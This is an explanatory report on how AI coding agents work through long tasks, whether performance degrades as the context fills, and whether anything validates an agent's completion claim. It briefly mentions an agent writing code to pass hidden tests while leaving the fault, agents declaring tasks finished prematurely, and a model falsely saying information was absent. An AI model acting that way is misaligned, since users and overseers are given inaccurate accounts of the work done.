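# Reliability of AI coding agents on long tasks: context degradation and the absence of automatic completion validation

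## How a coding agent works through a long task

An AI coding agent carries out software work from a written request, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. It combines a language model with software that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code on a real computer. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for one of the strongest public models, reports a score of 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a set of software engineering tasks, and describes engineering runs that last for days and coordinate hundreds of further agents. Runs that long raise two questions about reliability: whether an agent works less well the longer it goes on, and whether anything confirms that the task is finished when the agent stops. The answers to both depend on how the agent works.

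### Models, tokens and the context window

The *model* at the centre of an agent is a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue the text it receives. It processes text in *tokens*, which can be single characters, whole words or pieces of long words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives the length of a token in Gemini models as about four characters, and 100 tokens as 60 to 80 English words. Other companies' models divide text somewhat differently, so the same file's token count varies a little between models.

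Each call to the model takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a new one. The *context* is all the text the model is given in one call. The *context window* is the maximum length of the context and the reply combined, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory, separate from the far larger body of text used to train the model. The comparison fits because the model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so any information it needs about the current task has to be in the context each time.

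### The harness and its tools

A model on its own produces only text. The *harness* is the software around it that runs the loop, executes the model's commands and selects the text the model receives. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context.

The meaning of "agent" varies outside the companies' manuals. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* uses "agent" only for the decision-making loop that the model drives, and "harness" for the software that supports it. Lynch's *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?* (2026) uses "agent" for the software alone, comparing it to a body and the model to its brain. This report uses the more common definition, in which a coding agent is the model and the harness together, because some faults come from the model and others from the software.

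The model and the harness communicate through *tool calls*, which are pieces of model output in a fixed format that the harness treats as requests for action. Codex, for example, gives its model a tool for running commands, and a call to that tool includes the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. Other tools read files, edit them or search the web. The harness can refuse a call, depending on the permissions the user has set, and the model then receives the refusal instead of a result.

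### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small worked example, in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of program code. The harness first puts together a context from its standing instructions, the list of tools and the user's request. The first turn then runs as follows:

1. The harness sends the context to the model.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which proposes running the project's tests.
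3. The harness runs the tests and captures what they print, in this case three failures.
4. The harness adds the tool call and its output to the end of the context.
5. The harness calls the model again with the longer context, and the next turn begins.

In the second turn the model requests two files, the faulty code and its tests, and the harness adds their contents. In the third the model edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth reply contains no tool call, only a message that the bug is fixed, and that ends the run. (Bolin uses "turn" more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the agent's final answer, and notes that this can include hundreds of tool calls.)

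The context only grows in this process. Bolin shows that in Codex, each new input begins with the exact text of the previous one, and the harness adds new text to the end. One reason is that the provider can then reuse the computation it has already done on the earlier text. Without this reuse, the computing work would grow with the square of the conversation's length. Reuse doesn't shorten the context, though, so a wrong guess made in turn 5 about the bug and the output of a test that no longer exists are both still there at turn 100.

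A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, including every message, command and output. Claude Code saves this record to a file on the user's computer. In a short run, the context holds nearly the same text as the trajectory, but in a long one the harness replaces older text in the context with a summary (*compaction*) or starts a fresh agent with a written handover (a *context reset*). Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that deliberately keeps the log outside the context window, where the harness can fetch old events from it when the model needs them. The difference matters when studying failed runs, because an instruction in the trajectory may have been missing from the context when the model made its mistake.

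### How the context fills

Much of the context is loaded automatically at the start or returned by tools, rather than written by the user or the model. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a short session in Claude Code with illustrative token counts. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything, mostly standing instructions and notes on the project. The user's request to fix a login bug adds 45 tokens. The agent then reads four files, which add 1,100 to 2,400 tokens each. Searching the code adds another 600, and running the tests adds 1,200. When the agent reports that the bug is fixed, the context holds nearly 20,000 tokens, about a third of them from the four files.

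A long task repeats this many times over. Consider an invented run of 150 turns, in which each turn adds 2,000 tokens of tool output and 500 tokens of text from the model:

150 × (2,000 + 500) = 375,000 tokens

That is equivalent to 225,000 to 300,000 English words by Google's rule of thumb, or two to three long novels. The harness sends the whole context again at every call, so the model processes about 28 million tokens over the run. The context grows less evenly in real runs than in this example, because some turns add a single line of output while one long log file can add many thousands of tokens.

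The leading models have context windows large enough for such a run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of one million tokens for a model released in September 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists the same maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and OpenAI's *Compare models* shows the same total for its two latest models. Smaller windows remain in use. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, a model that anyone can download and run, accepts up to 256,000 tokens, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a window of 200,000. The table shows how long the invented run could continue in each window, not counting the text loaded at the start.

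| Model | Context window (tokens) | Turns until the invented run fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 200,000 | 80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 256,000 | about 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 (input at most 922,000) | about 370 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1,000,000 | 400 |

With a large window, the 150 turns therefore fill well under half of the space. Running out of room is a problem for smaller models and very long runs, but the more interesting question is whether the work gets worse long before the window is full.

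### Benchmarks and hidden tests

Much of the research on coding agents uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Two benchmarks come up repeatedly.

SWE-bench, which a team led from Princeton University released in 2023, gives the agent a real issue report from an open-source Python project and the project's code from before the developers fixed the issue. The agent succeeds if its code passes the tests that came with their fix and still passes the tests that the project passed before.

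Terminal-Bench, which Stanford University and the Laude Institute launched in 2025, gives the agent a command line and a task, such as building a program from source code or setting up a server. When the agent stops, tests check the state of the machine.

The score depends on *hidden tests*, which the agent never sees. In the login example, suppose the agent had changed auth.ts so that the program accepted every login. The three visible tests might well pass if they only check that valid users can get in, but a hidden test that tries an expired login would fail. If the agent could read that test, it could write code to pass it and leave the fault in place for every other case.

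A benchmark's hidden tests also come from outside the agent and run after it has stopped, whatever its last message was. In ordinary work, a developer who asks for a new feature seldom has tests for it already.

### Two separate claims

*Context degradation*, more often called "context rot", is the claimed fall in an agent's performance as its context fills, even if the task stays the same. Anthropic states in its documentation that language models in general lose accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows. Yet it also announced Claude Fable 5 as a model that "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long-running tasks. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Fable 5 has a context window of one million tokens. In a run of several million, the harness must have shortened or cleared the text along the way. Neither statement quantifies the loss, and a loss too small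 to notice would be compatible with both.

The second claim is that nothing checks by default whether the task is finished. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a run ordinarily stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. Anthropic does describe verification as one of the three phases of Claude Code's loop, and in the auth.ts example the model reran the tests before reporting success. But the model chooses which checks to run, if any, and then writes the *completion claim*, the statement that the task is done. The harness accepts that claim unless someone has added a further check.

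An agent could have either fault without the other. A model that worked as well with 900,000 tokens in its context as with 9,000 could still stop at turn 12 with half of the requested feature missing, and the harness would not prevent this. Lynch recalls that in early 2025 a coding agent would often declare tasks finished when "work had barely begun". Lynch gives no token counts, but so little work had probably not filled much of the context window.

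A harness could run a thorough set of tests each time the agent reports that it has finished, and send it back to work until they pass. Unfinished work would then rarely get through. But each return to work would start from a longer context than the last. If the model got worse as its context grew, the agent might spend many turns on a repair that it could have made quickly at the start, or never manage it.

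The faults can also occur together. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early as it approached its context limit, but Claude Opus 4.5 did not do so in the same harness. When an agent stops early like this, the long context causes the stop, and the unfinished work is accepted because nothing checks whether it is complete. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence for either claim. Testing the first claim requires varying the amount of text while keeping the task the same, and testing the second requires comparing what agents report with what they have built.

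## Theoretical reasons to expect decline on long tasks

An agent can fail more often on long tasks even if it works as well in the last hour as in the first, because a long task offers more chances to fail. This effect, called *error compounding*, can occur without context degradation. To show that a growing context harms an agent, researchers therefore need to know how often the agent would fail without context degradation.

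### More steps, more chances to fail

Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that the agent gets each one right with probability p, and that a single failed step ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent of each other, the probability of success is:

P(success) = pⁿ

If p is the probability that the agent gets each step right, the probability of completing the task falls below one half at 69 steps when p = 0.99 and at 693 steps when p = 0.999. The agent gets about ten times as far because its error rate per step is ten times lower.

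If each turn in the invented 150-turn run counts as one step, an agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes the task 22% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right finishes it 86% of the time. On a ten-step task, the same two agents would succeed 90% and 99% of the time, so a short test greatly understates how much they differ on long tasks.

### METR's time horizon

Real tasks aren't divided into equal steps, so the best-known measure of task length is how long the task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the human working time for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

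METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's time horizon. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on each task, normally six times, and fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

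In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report that relies partly on The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

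The growth in time horizons is better established than their value. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. The previous set had the same problem, since METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

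### The half-life argument

Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, is called the *hazard rate*. If it is constant, the chance of success declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would then have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

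This is the pⁿ model with very small steps. It predicts that the horizon for a success rate of q is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which is 0.25 of the 50% horizon, compared with the predicted 0.32. Ord considered that close enough, given the noisy data.

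People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant hazard rate, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would have been less than 1%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the data may combine people of different ability.

Hamilton (2026) fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that determines how the hazard rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the constant rate and accepted that the rate falls. Ord also warned that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain, because the Weibull curve puts it at a twentieth of the value from METR's curve and the data don't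 favour either curve.

The curve compares different tasks, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such a comparison can't establish that the risk of failure falls within a task. Such a fall would be evidence against the claim that agents get worse as they go on. Suppose, for example, that half the tasks of every length have a half-life of one hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, with a constant risk within each task. The agent then fails 28% of one-hour tasks, but its success rate falls only from 25.0% on ten-hour tasks to 23.4% on eleven-hour tasks, a relative drop of 7%. The risk per hour seems to have fallen by three quarters, although it is constant within every task, because almost all the successes on ten-hour tasks come from the easier kind.

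Zhao used repeated runs to separate the two possibilities. If tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, an agent that succeeds once on a task will usually succeed again. The more the runs agree, the more of the apparent decline comes from differences between tasks. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model in METR's data. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising risk. This is weak support for degradation because it depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as independent runs, and because the effect disappears in the newer data when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people were timed completing. Even if the effect is real, the cause could be that difficulty grows faster than human completion time, rather than that the agent gets worse during the run.

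METR's own figures also suggest that differences between tasks matter a great deal. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were a fresh series of independent risks, with a 50% chance of success overall, GPT-5 would succeed in all six runs on only one task in 64.

Human time may measure how hard a task is rather than how many chances to fail it contains. Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length somewhat like a chess opponent's rating. In the simplest version, an agent with a horizon of h succeeds on a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). This gives 50% at t = h and 80% at a quarter of h, the ratio METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without assuming that a task is made of steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On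 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's tasks barely become harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If the risk per minute were constant, a 30-minute task would contain 15 times as much risk as a 2-minute one. The half-life is still a convenient rule of thumb, but it is poor evidence about what happens during a run.

### Recovery and shared causes

The pⁿ model assumes that no failed step can be corrected, but coding agents often correct their mistakes, as when a test fails and the agent edits the code again. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of success falls below one half at 693 steps instead of 69. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter as much as avoiding them. However, an agent must notice a mistake to repair it, so recovery depends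 on the checks it chooses to run, and a silent error may remain at the end of the task.

The model also assumes that steps fail independently, so it underestimates success rates on long tasks when failures share a cause. For example, an agent might misread the request in 1% of runs and get every step wrong in those runs, but make no mistakes in the others. It would succeed on 99% of steps and 99% of whole tasks, however long the tasks are. For a 150-step task, the pⁿ model would predict a success rate of 22%.

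Errors that cause further errors have the opposite effect. If a wrong edit in step 20 makes steps 21 to 40 harder, the success rate per step falls during the run, and an estimate of p from short tasks will be too high. Recovery has a similar drawback, because each repair adds turns and lengthens the context.

### Why a longer context could make each step harder

The main theoretical reason to expect context degradation is how models find information in their context. When a model produces a token, it draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called *attention*. Attention scores each earlier token for relevance, and a function called *softmax* converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all tokens. A token with a high weight strongly influences what the model computes next.

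Because the weights have to add up to one, every extra token takes a share. Suppose that one relevant token, such as the name of a function that the user said not to change, has a score 8 points above n distractors, which all have the same score. Its weight is:

e⁸ / (e⁸ + n), where e⁸ ≈ 2,981

| Distractors (n) | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 2.9% |
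| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

The relevant token has the same score in every row, and only the amount of other text changes. To keep a weight of 23% among a million distractors, the token would need a lead of 12.6 points instead of 8.

A model could in principle learn to produce larger leads, but *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proved that its attention must still spread out as the number of items grows at the time of use, whatever it has learned. The paper shows this problem even in a task as simple as finding the largest item in a list. As a partial remedy, it proposes an *adaptive temperature*, which adjusts how sharply softmax separates the scores. In the example above, dividing all the scores by 0.63 would widen the lead from 8 to about 12.6 and restore the weight of 23%.

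The calculation leaves out a lot. A real model performs attention many times in parallel and in many successive layers, so one part can find the right region of the text and another can pick out the detail. Most tokens in a long context have little to do with the current step and may score far below the relevant one, so a million tokens can have the effect of a much smaller number. The influences of many weak distractors may also partly cancel out. And an agent can reopen a file, which puts a fresh copy of the relevant text at the end of the context.

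Other omissions make the calculation too optimistic. Distractors in a coding run are often near copies of the relevant text. After three edits to auth.ts, the context may hold four versions of a function, and only the last is correct. If all four get the same score, the correct one can have at most a quarter of the weight, even in a short context. The content of the older text can also matter, as well as its amount, for example if a model repeats the kinds of errors in its own earlier output (*self-conditioning*).

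Training could also contribute to the decline. A model learns to use distant information from examples that require it, and such examples are probably scarce. Few documents are as long as the hypothetical 375,000-token run, and fewer still contain words that depend on a detail from hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier. Developers can train on long agent runs instead, but one such run uses as many tokens as 37 runs of 10,000 tokens and may provide only one success or failure to learn from. This argument is plausible but doesn't rest on a measured effect, and it weakens as developers produce more long training runs.

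Neither argument is enough to predict how much worse an agent will do on long tasks. A model may still answer correctly when the relevant token gets only 0.3% of the attention, so the loss can only be measured by experiment.

### Three effects that look alike

Any of these effects could explain why a benchmark shows lower success on longer tasks. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates three of them.

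With *error compounding*, each part of a long task is no harder than it would be on its own, but more parts have to succeed. Researchers can test for it by measuring the agent's success rate on each part separately, multiplying those rates, and comparing the result with its success rate on the whole task.

*Harder local work* means that longer tasks contain parts that would be difficult even on their own, such as a vague requirement or a bug that no test reveals. A fair comparison of short and long tasks therefore needs tasks whose parts are equally difficult for the agent.

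*History dependence* means that earlier work in the run makes later work harder. The cause may be the text in the context, the state of the code or an uncorrected mistake. Context degradation is the narrower case in which the cause is the text. Researchers can test for it by comparing runs that keep their history with runs in which the history is cleared, shortened or repaired.

A description of a task's length should also cover how much its steps depend on one another. Peng and colleagues contrast one hundred independent renames in a codebase with a change that runs from the database format through the storage code to the programs that use it. The renames involve more work. The database change may have only four stages, but each builds on the one before. Two such tasks could take a person the same time, so they would count as equal when measured by time horizon.

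### The horizon residual

To measure what error compounding leaves unexplained, Peng and colleagues propose a comparison between short and full runs. Researchers first divide a long task into stages, each with a condition for success that they can check. They start the agent at the beginning of each stage, with the earlier stages already complete, and record how often it succeeds. Multiplying these rates gives the expected success rate for the whole task. They then let the same agent do the whole task in one run and compare the results:

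horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success)

The residual is zero if the full run goes as well as predicted from the separate stages, positive if it goes worse, and negative if it goes better, for example because the agent recovers from mistakes in ways that the multiplication doesn't include. Its unit is the *nat*, the usual unit for natural logarithms.

In Peng and colleagues' example, an agent has to make four independent repairs and succeeds on each one 80% of the time when it starts fresh. The expected success rate is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so more than half of the runs should fail even if the task's length does no harm. Suppose the agent completes all four only 10% of the time. The residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41 nats, which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as expected.

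If researchers also record where the full runs fail, they can divide the residual between the stages. Peng and colleagues give illustrative values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 nats for the four repairs, which correspond to the following success rates.

| Repair | Success from a fresh start | Success in the full run, if earlier repairs succeeded | Share of the residual (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 0.2 |
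| 2 | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

The largest shortfall is at the third repair, but its cause may be elsewhere. The agent may have changed a shared function during the first repair, and nothing depended on it until the third. The shortfall would be the same if the agent had instead lost track of the request in a long context or skipped a test after the second repair.

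Part of the residual may come from the measurement. Starting the agent at the third repair tells it which problem to work on, whereas in the full run it may have to find that out. Separate stages may also give the agent more time and attempts in total. Peng and colleagues accept that two reasonable ways of setting up the stages could produce residuals with opposite signs. They advise researchers to draw a conclusion only if the sign stays the same across such setups.

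Small samples add further uncertainty. With 100 trials of each repair and 100 full runs, Peng and colleagues' approximate formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 2.0 nats for the example. With 20 of each, the interval widens to roughly 0 to 2.8 nats, so the same percentages would be little evidence of a shortfall.

To find the cause, researchers need to change one thing at a time. They could stop the run before the third repair, clear the context but keep the agent's code, and then resume. In other runs, they could keep the context and replace the code with a correct version. If success at the third repair returned to 80% only when they cleared the context, the accumulated text would be the likely cause. If it returned only when they replaced the code, the likely cause would be the agent's earlier edits. The benchmarks ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone provide parts of this comparison, but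 Peng and colleagues found no study that had carried out their full procedure.

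## Experiments that lengthen the input and keep the task the same

The most direct test of context degradation is to give a model the same task several times and change only the amount of other text in the context. If the score falls as text is added, error compounding isn't the cause, because the model has no more steps to get right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a model's *effective context length* as the largest context at which it still meets a chosen reliability threshold on a chosen kind of work. To find it, the guide recommends adding controlled amounts of text to the same tasks and running each task several times at each length, since a single run can't separate an effect of length from ordinary variation.

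*Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, showed that models often underuse information in the middle of a long prompt, as Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues note in *CORVUS* (2026). Later experimenters therefore tried many positions for the relevant text, or put it where models find it most easily.

### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, covers 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma works on retrieval (selecting the text a model should read), so it has a commercial interest in showing that less text is better. It published its code so that others can repeat the tests.

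Most of the tests are versions of *needle in a haystack*. The experimenter hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. Models already scored almost perfectly on the standard version, in which the question and the needle share words. Chroma used essays by the investor Paul Graham and a collection of research papers as haystacks, and tried eight lengths and 11 needle positions. In one test, the model had to find the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate, and one needle contained the answer, which was to write every week.

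The first experiment varied how closely the needle resembled the question. Chroma wrote eight needles for each of two questions and measured the resemblance by *cosine similarity*, which compares numerical representations of two texts' meanings and gives 1 for a perfect match. Scores ranged from about 0.45 to 0.83. In short inputs, the better models found even the least similar needles. As the haystack grew, performance fell faster for those needles than for the more similar ones. The question-needle pairs were the same at every length, so their difficulty alone can't explain the fall. The needle's position made no notable difference.

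NoLiMa, a benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues (2025), removes the words shared by the question and the passage that answers it. For example, a model must say which character has been to Helsinki when the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Models' performance on NoLiMa drops significantly as the text grows. But a model also has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma calculated that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-passage pairs need outside knowledge of this kind, so the benchmark measures that knowledge as well as the ability to find information in a long text.

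Chroma's second experiment added *distractors*, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. One gave advice from a college professor instead of a classmate, and another gave a classmate's advice that the author no longer believed. A single distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. Two of the four accounted for most of the wrong answers. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer. In a coding run, such an answer could lead to a wrong edit.

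The order and topic of the haystack's text also affected performance. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order than when the essays kept their logical flow. Chroma had expected the opposite and offers no firm explanation. Models found needles about writing harder to locate among essays than needles about research papers, but the needle's topic made little difference when the haystack was research papers. Token count alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will work, since two contexts of the same length can degrade its performance by different amounts.

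A more realistic test used LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Chroma gave each model 306 questions twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Claude models showed the largest gap, mainly because they declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, replied that the chat history lacked two dates that were in it. Letting models reason before answering raised their scores on both versions but didn't close the gap. This comparison isolates the effect of length less well than the needle tests do, because the short version also removes the distractors and nearly all of the searching.

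In the last test, models had to copy a list of up to 10,000 words that were all the same except one. Every model did worse as the list grew. Some outputs became unrelated to the task. For example, partway through a list of 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B began to write about needing a break and going to the beach. The output in this test grows along with the input, so compounding errors may explain part of the decline.

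Chroma presents most of these results as graphs, which show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. The needle tests are the strongest evidence because the question, the needle and the length of the answer stay the same as the input gets longer.

### Separating length from retrieval

A model can fail on a long input because it doesn't find the relevant text or because it finds the text but uses it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured these two failures separately in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They used four kinds of short problem: adding three numbers from a list of 50, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and writing a function from its description (HumanEval). They split each problem into evidence and question and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. In one run the model had to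 recite the evidence and question exactly, and in another it had to solve the problem.

With essays as filler, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Across the four tasks, much of the loss occurred within the first 7,000 tokens, well before recitation began to decline.

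Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting. When they replaced the essays with blank spaces, Llama and a second small model, Mistral 7B, still lost at least 7% on every task at 30,000 tokens. When they moved the evidence next to the question, losses still reached 20%. Finally, they *masked* the filler, so the model's attention skipped it. The model could then use only the tokens of the original short problem, with a large gap between their positions.

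| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Masked tokens take no share of the attention, so diluted attention can't explain these losses. Du and colleagues suspect that training leaves models less able to handle some positions than others. But the test is artificial, since training is unlikely to have included gaps of 30,000 positions. Llama lost 50 points on HumanEval with masked filler and only about 19 with blank spaces, which suggests that the masking itself caused some of the loss.

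The larger commercial models mostly held up better when Du and colleagues padded the input with blank spaces. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o still solved every addition problem but lost 7 points on GSM8K and 3 on HumanEval. Gemini 2.0 lost 2 points on HumanEval and gained 6 on GSM8K. The main exception was a Claude model whose MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model was probably declining to answer or replying in a form that the scoring didn't accept. Du and colleagues didn't test recitation on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs. The evidence that performance falls even when retrieval is perfect therefore comes from two small models.

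As a remedy, Du and colleagues also had the model recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a new prompt without the rest of the text. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no filler. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a different benchmark. A coding agent that reopens a file applies only part of this remedy, because it repeats the relevant text but keeps the old text in its context.

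### Random code in a coding agent's context

In all of these experiments the model answers a single prompt. The closest test on coding agents is *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei study mainly about the cost of running agents. Its agents used open models, mostly Qwen3.6-27B, to fix issues from SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people have checked for quality. In the main experiments, each run could last up to 50 turns or 64,000 tokens.

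Some runs started with only the issue report. Others also received about 14,000 tokens of code that a retrieval program had selected as relevant to the issue. The harness replaced this code with a short index of file locations when the agent first edited a file or at turn 8, whichever came first. As a control, Yang and colleagues gave the agent random code of the same length. If the relevant code changed the agent's behaviour only by making the context longer, the random code should have had the same effect.

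It didn't. On SWE-bench Verified, the relevant code reduced the number of commands for reading and searching by 6.64 per run, or 32%, whereas random code left it almost unchanged, at 0.68 more. The agent searched less because the code was relevant. However, the relevant code didn't measurably help it to fix more issues:

| Tasks | Change in share of issues resolved with relevant code (percentage points) |
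|---|---|
| SWE-bench, outside Verified | −1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, first set | +3.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 217 new tasks | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 183 tasks where the agent could run tests | −0.3 |

The 3.8-point gain came from 13 tasks that went better and 10 that went worse, a difference chance could easily produce. For the 217 new tasks, Yang and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 5 points in either direction.

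Yang and colleagues discuss resolve rates for the relevant code only, so the experiment doesn't establish whether length alone made the agent fail more often. An agent could search as much as before and still write worse code. The results for relevant code don't settle the question either, because the code's relevance might have helped the agent as much as its length hurt. The extra code was also less than a twenty-fifth of the 375,000 tokens in the invented 150-turn run, and the harness removed it early. Yang and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning mode where they could.

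The content of added text matters to coding agents. In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents material from earlier, related tasks. With well-chosen summaries averaging 217 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 23.4% of tasks instead of 19.7%. Unfiltered or wrongly chosen material helped little or made results worse. Such material can mislead an agent as well as lengthen its context, so the harm can't be attributed to length alone.

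### Scores of newer models

The models that Chroma and Du and colleagues tested are now well behind the best ones, and scores on long-context benchmarks rose quickly during 2026. In one such benchmark, MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the model reads a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, for example the third. The common 8-needle version contains eight such requests. The task resembles Chroma's distractor test.

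The first three scores below come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey published in March, and the other two come from OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | MRCR v2, 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | MRCR v2, 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.5% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
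| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

In the longest range, OpenAI's models improved from 36.6% to 96.3% in about six months. GPT-5.6 Sol still lost nearly 18 points between the two ranges, but GPT-6 Astra lost fewer than four. OpenAI reports each model's best result across its effort settings, so a user who chooses a faster setting may get worse results.

A good score at short lengths is weak evidence of a good score at longer ones. *Long Context Benchmarks* points out that GPT-5.2 looked nearly perfect on this kind of test, scoring 98.2% between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, but its context window ended at 256,000. The decline beyond that point became visible only when GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million tokens.

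In GraphWalks, the model receives a long list of connections between points in a network and has to trace them outwards from a starting point, a procedure called *breadth-first search*. This requires more than finding a passage. Agentpedia, a website that quotes the June 2026 system card from Anthropic (2026), gives F1 scores for two of the company's models. F1 scores penalise both missing and wrong answers and have a maximum of 100.

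| Model | Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | Breadth-first search, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
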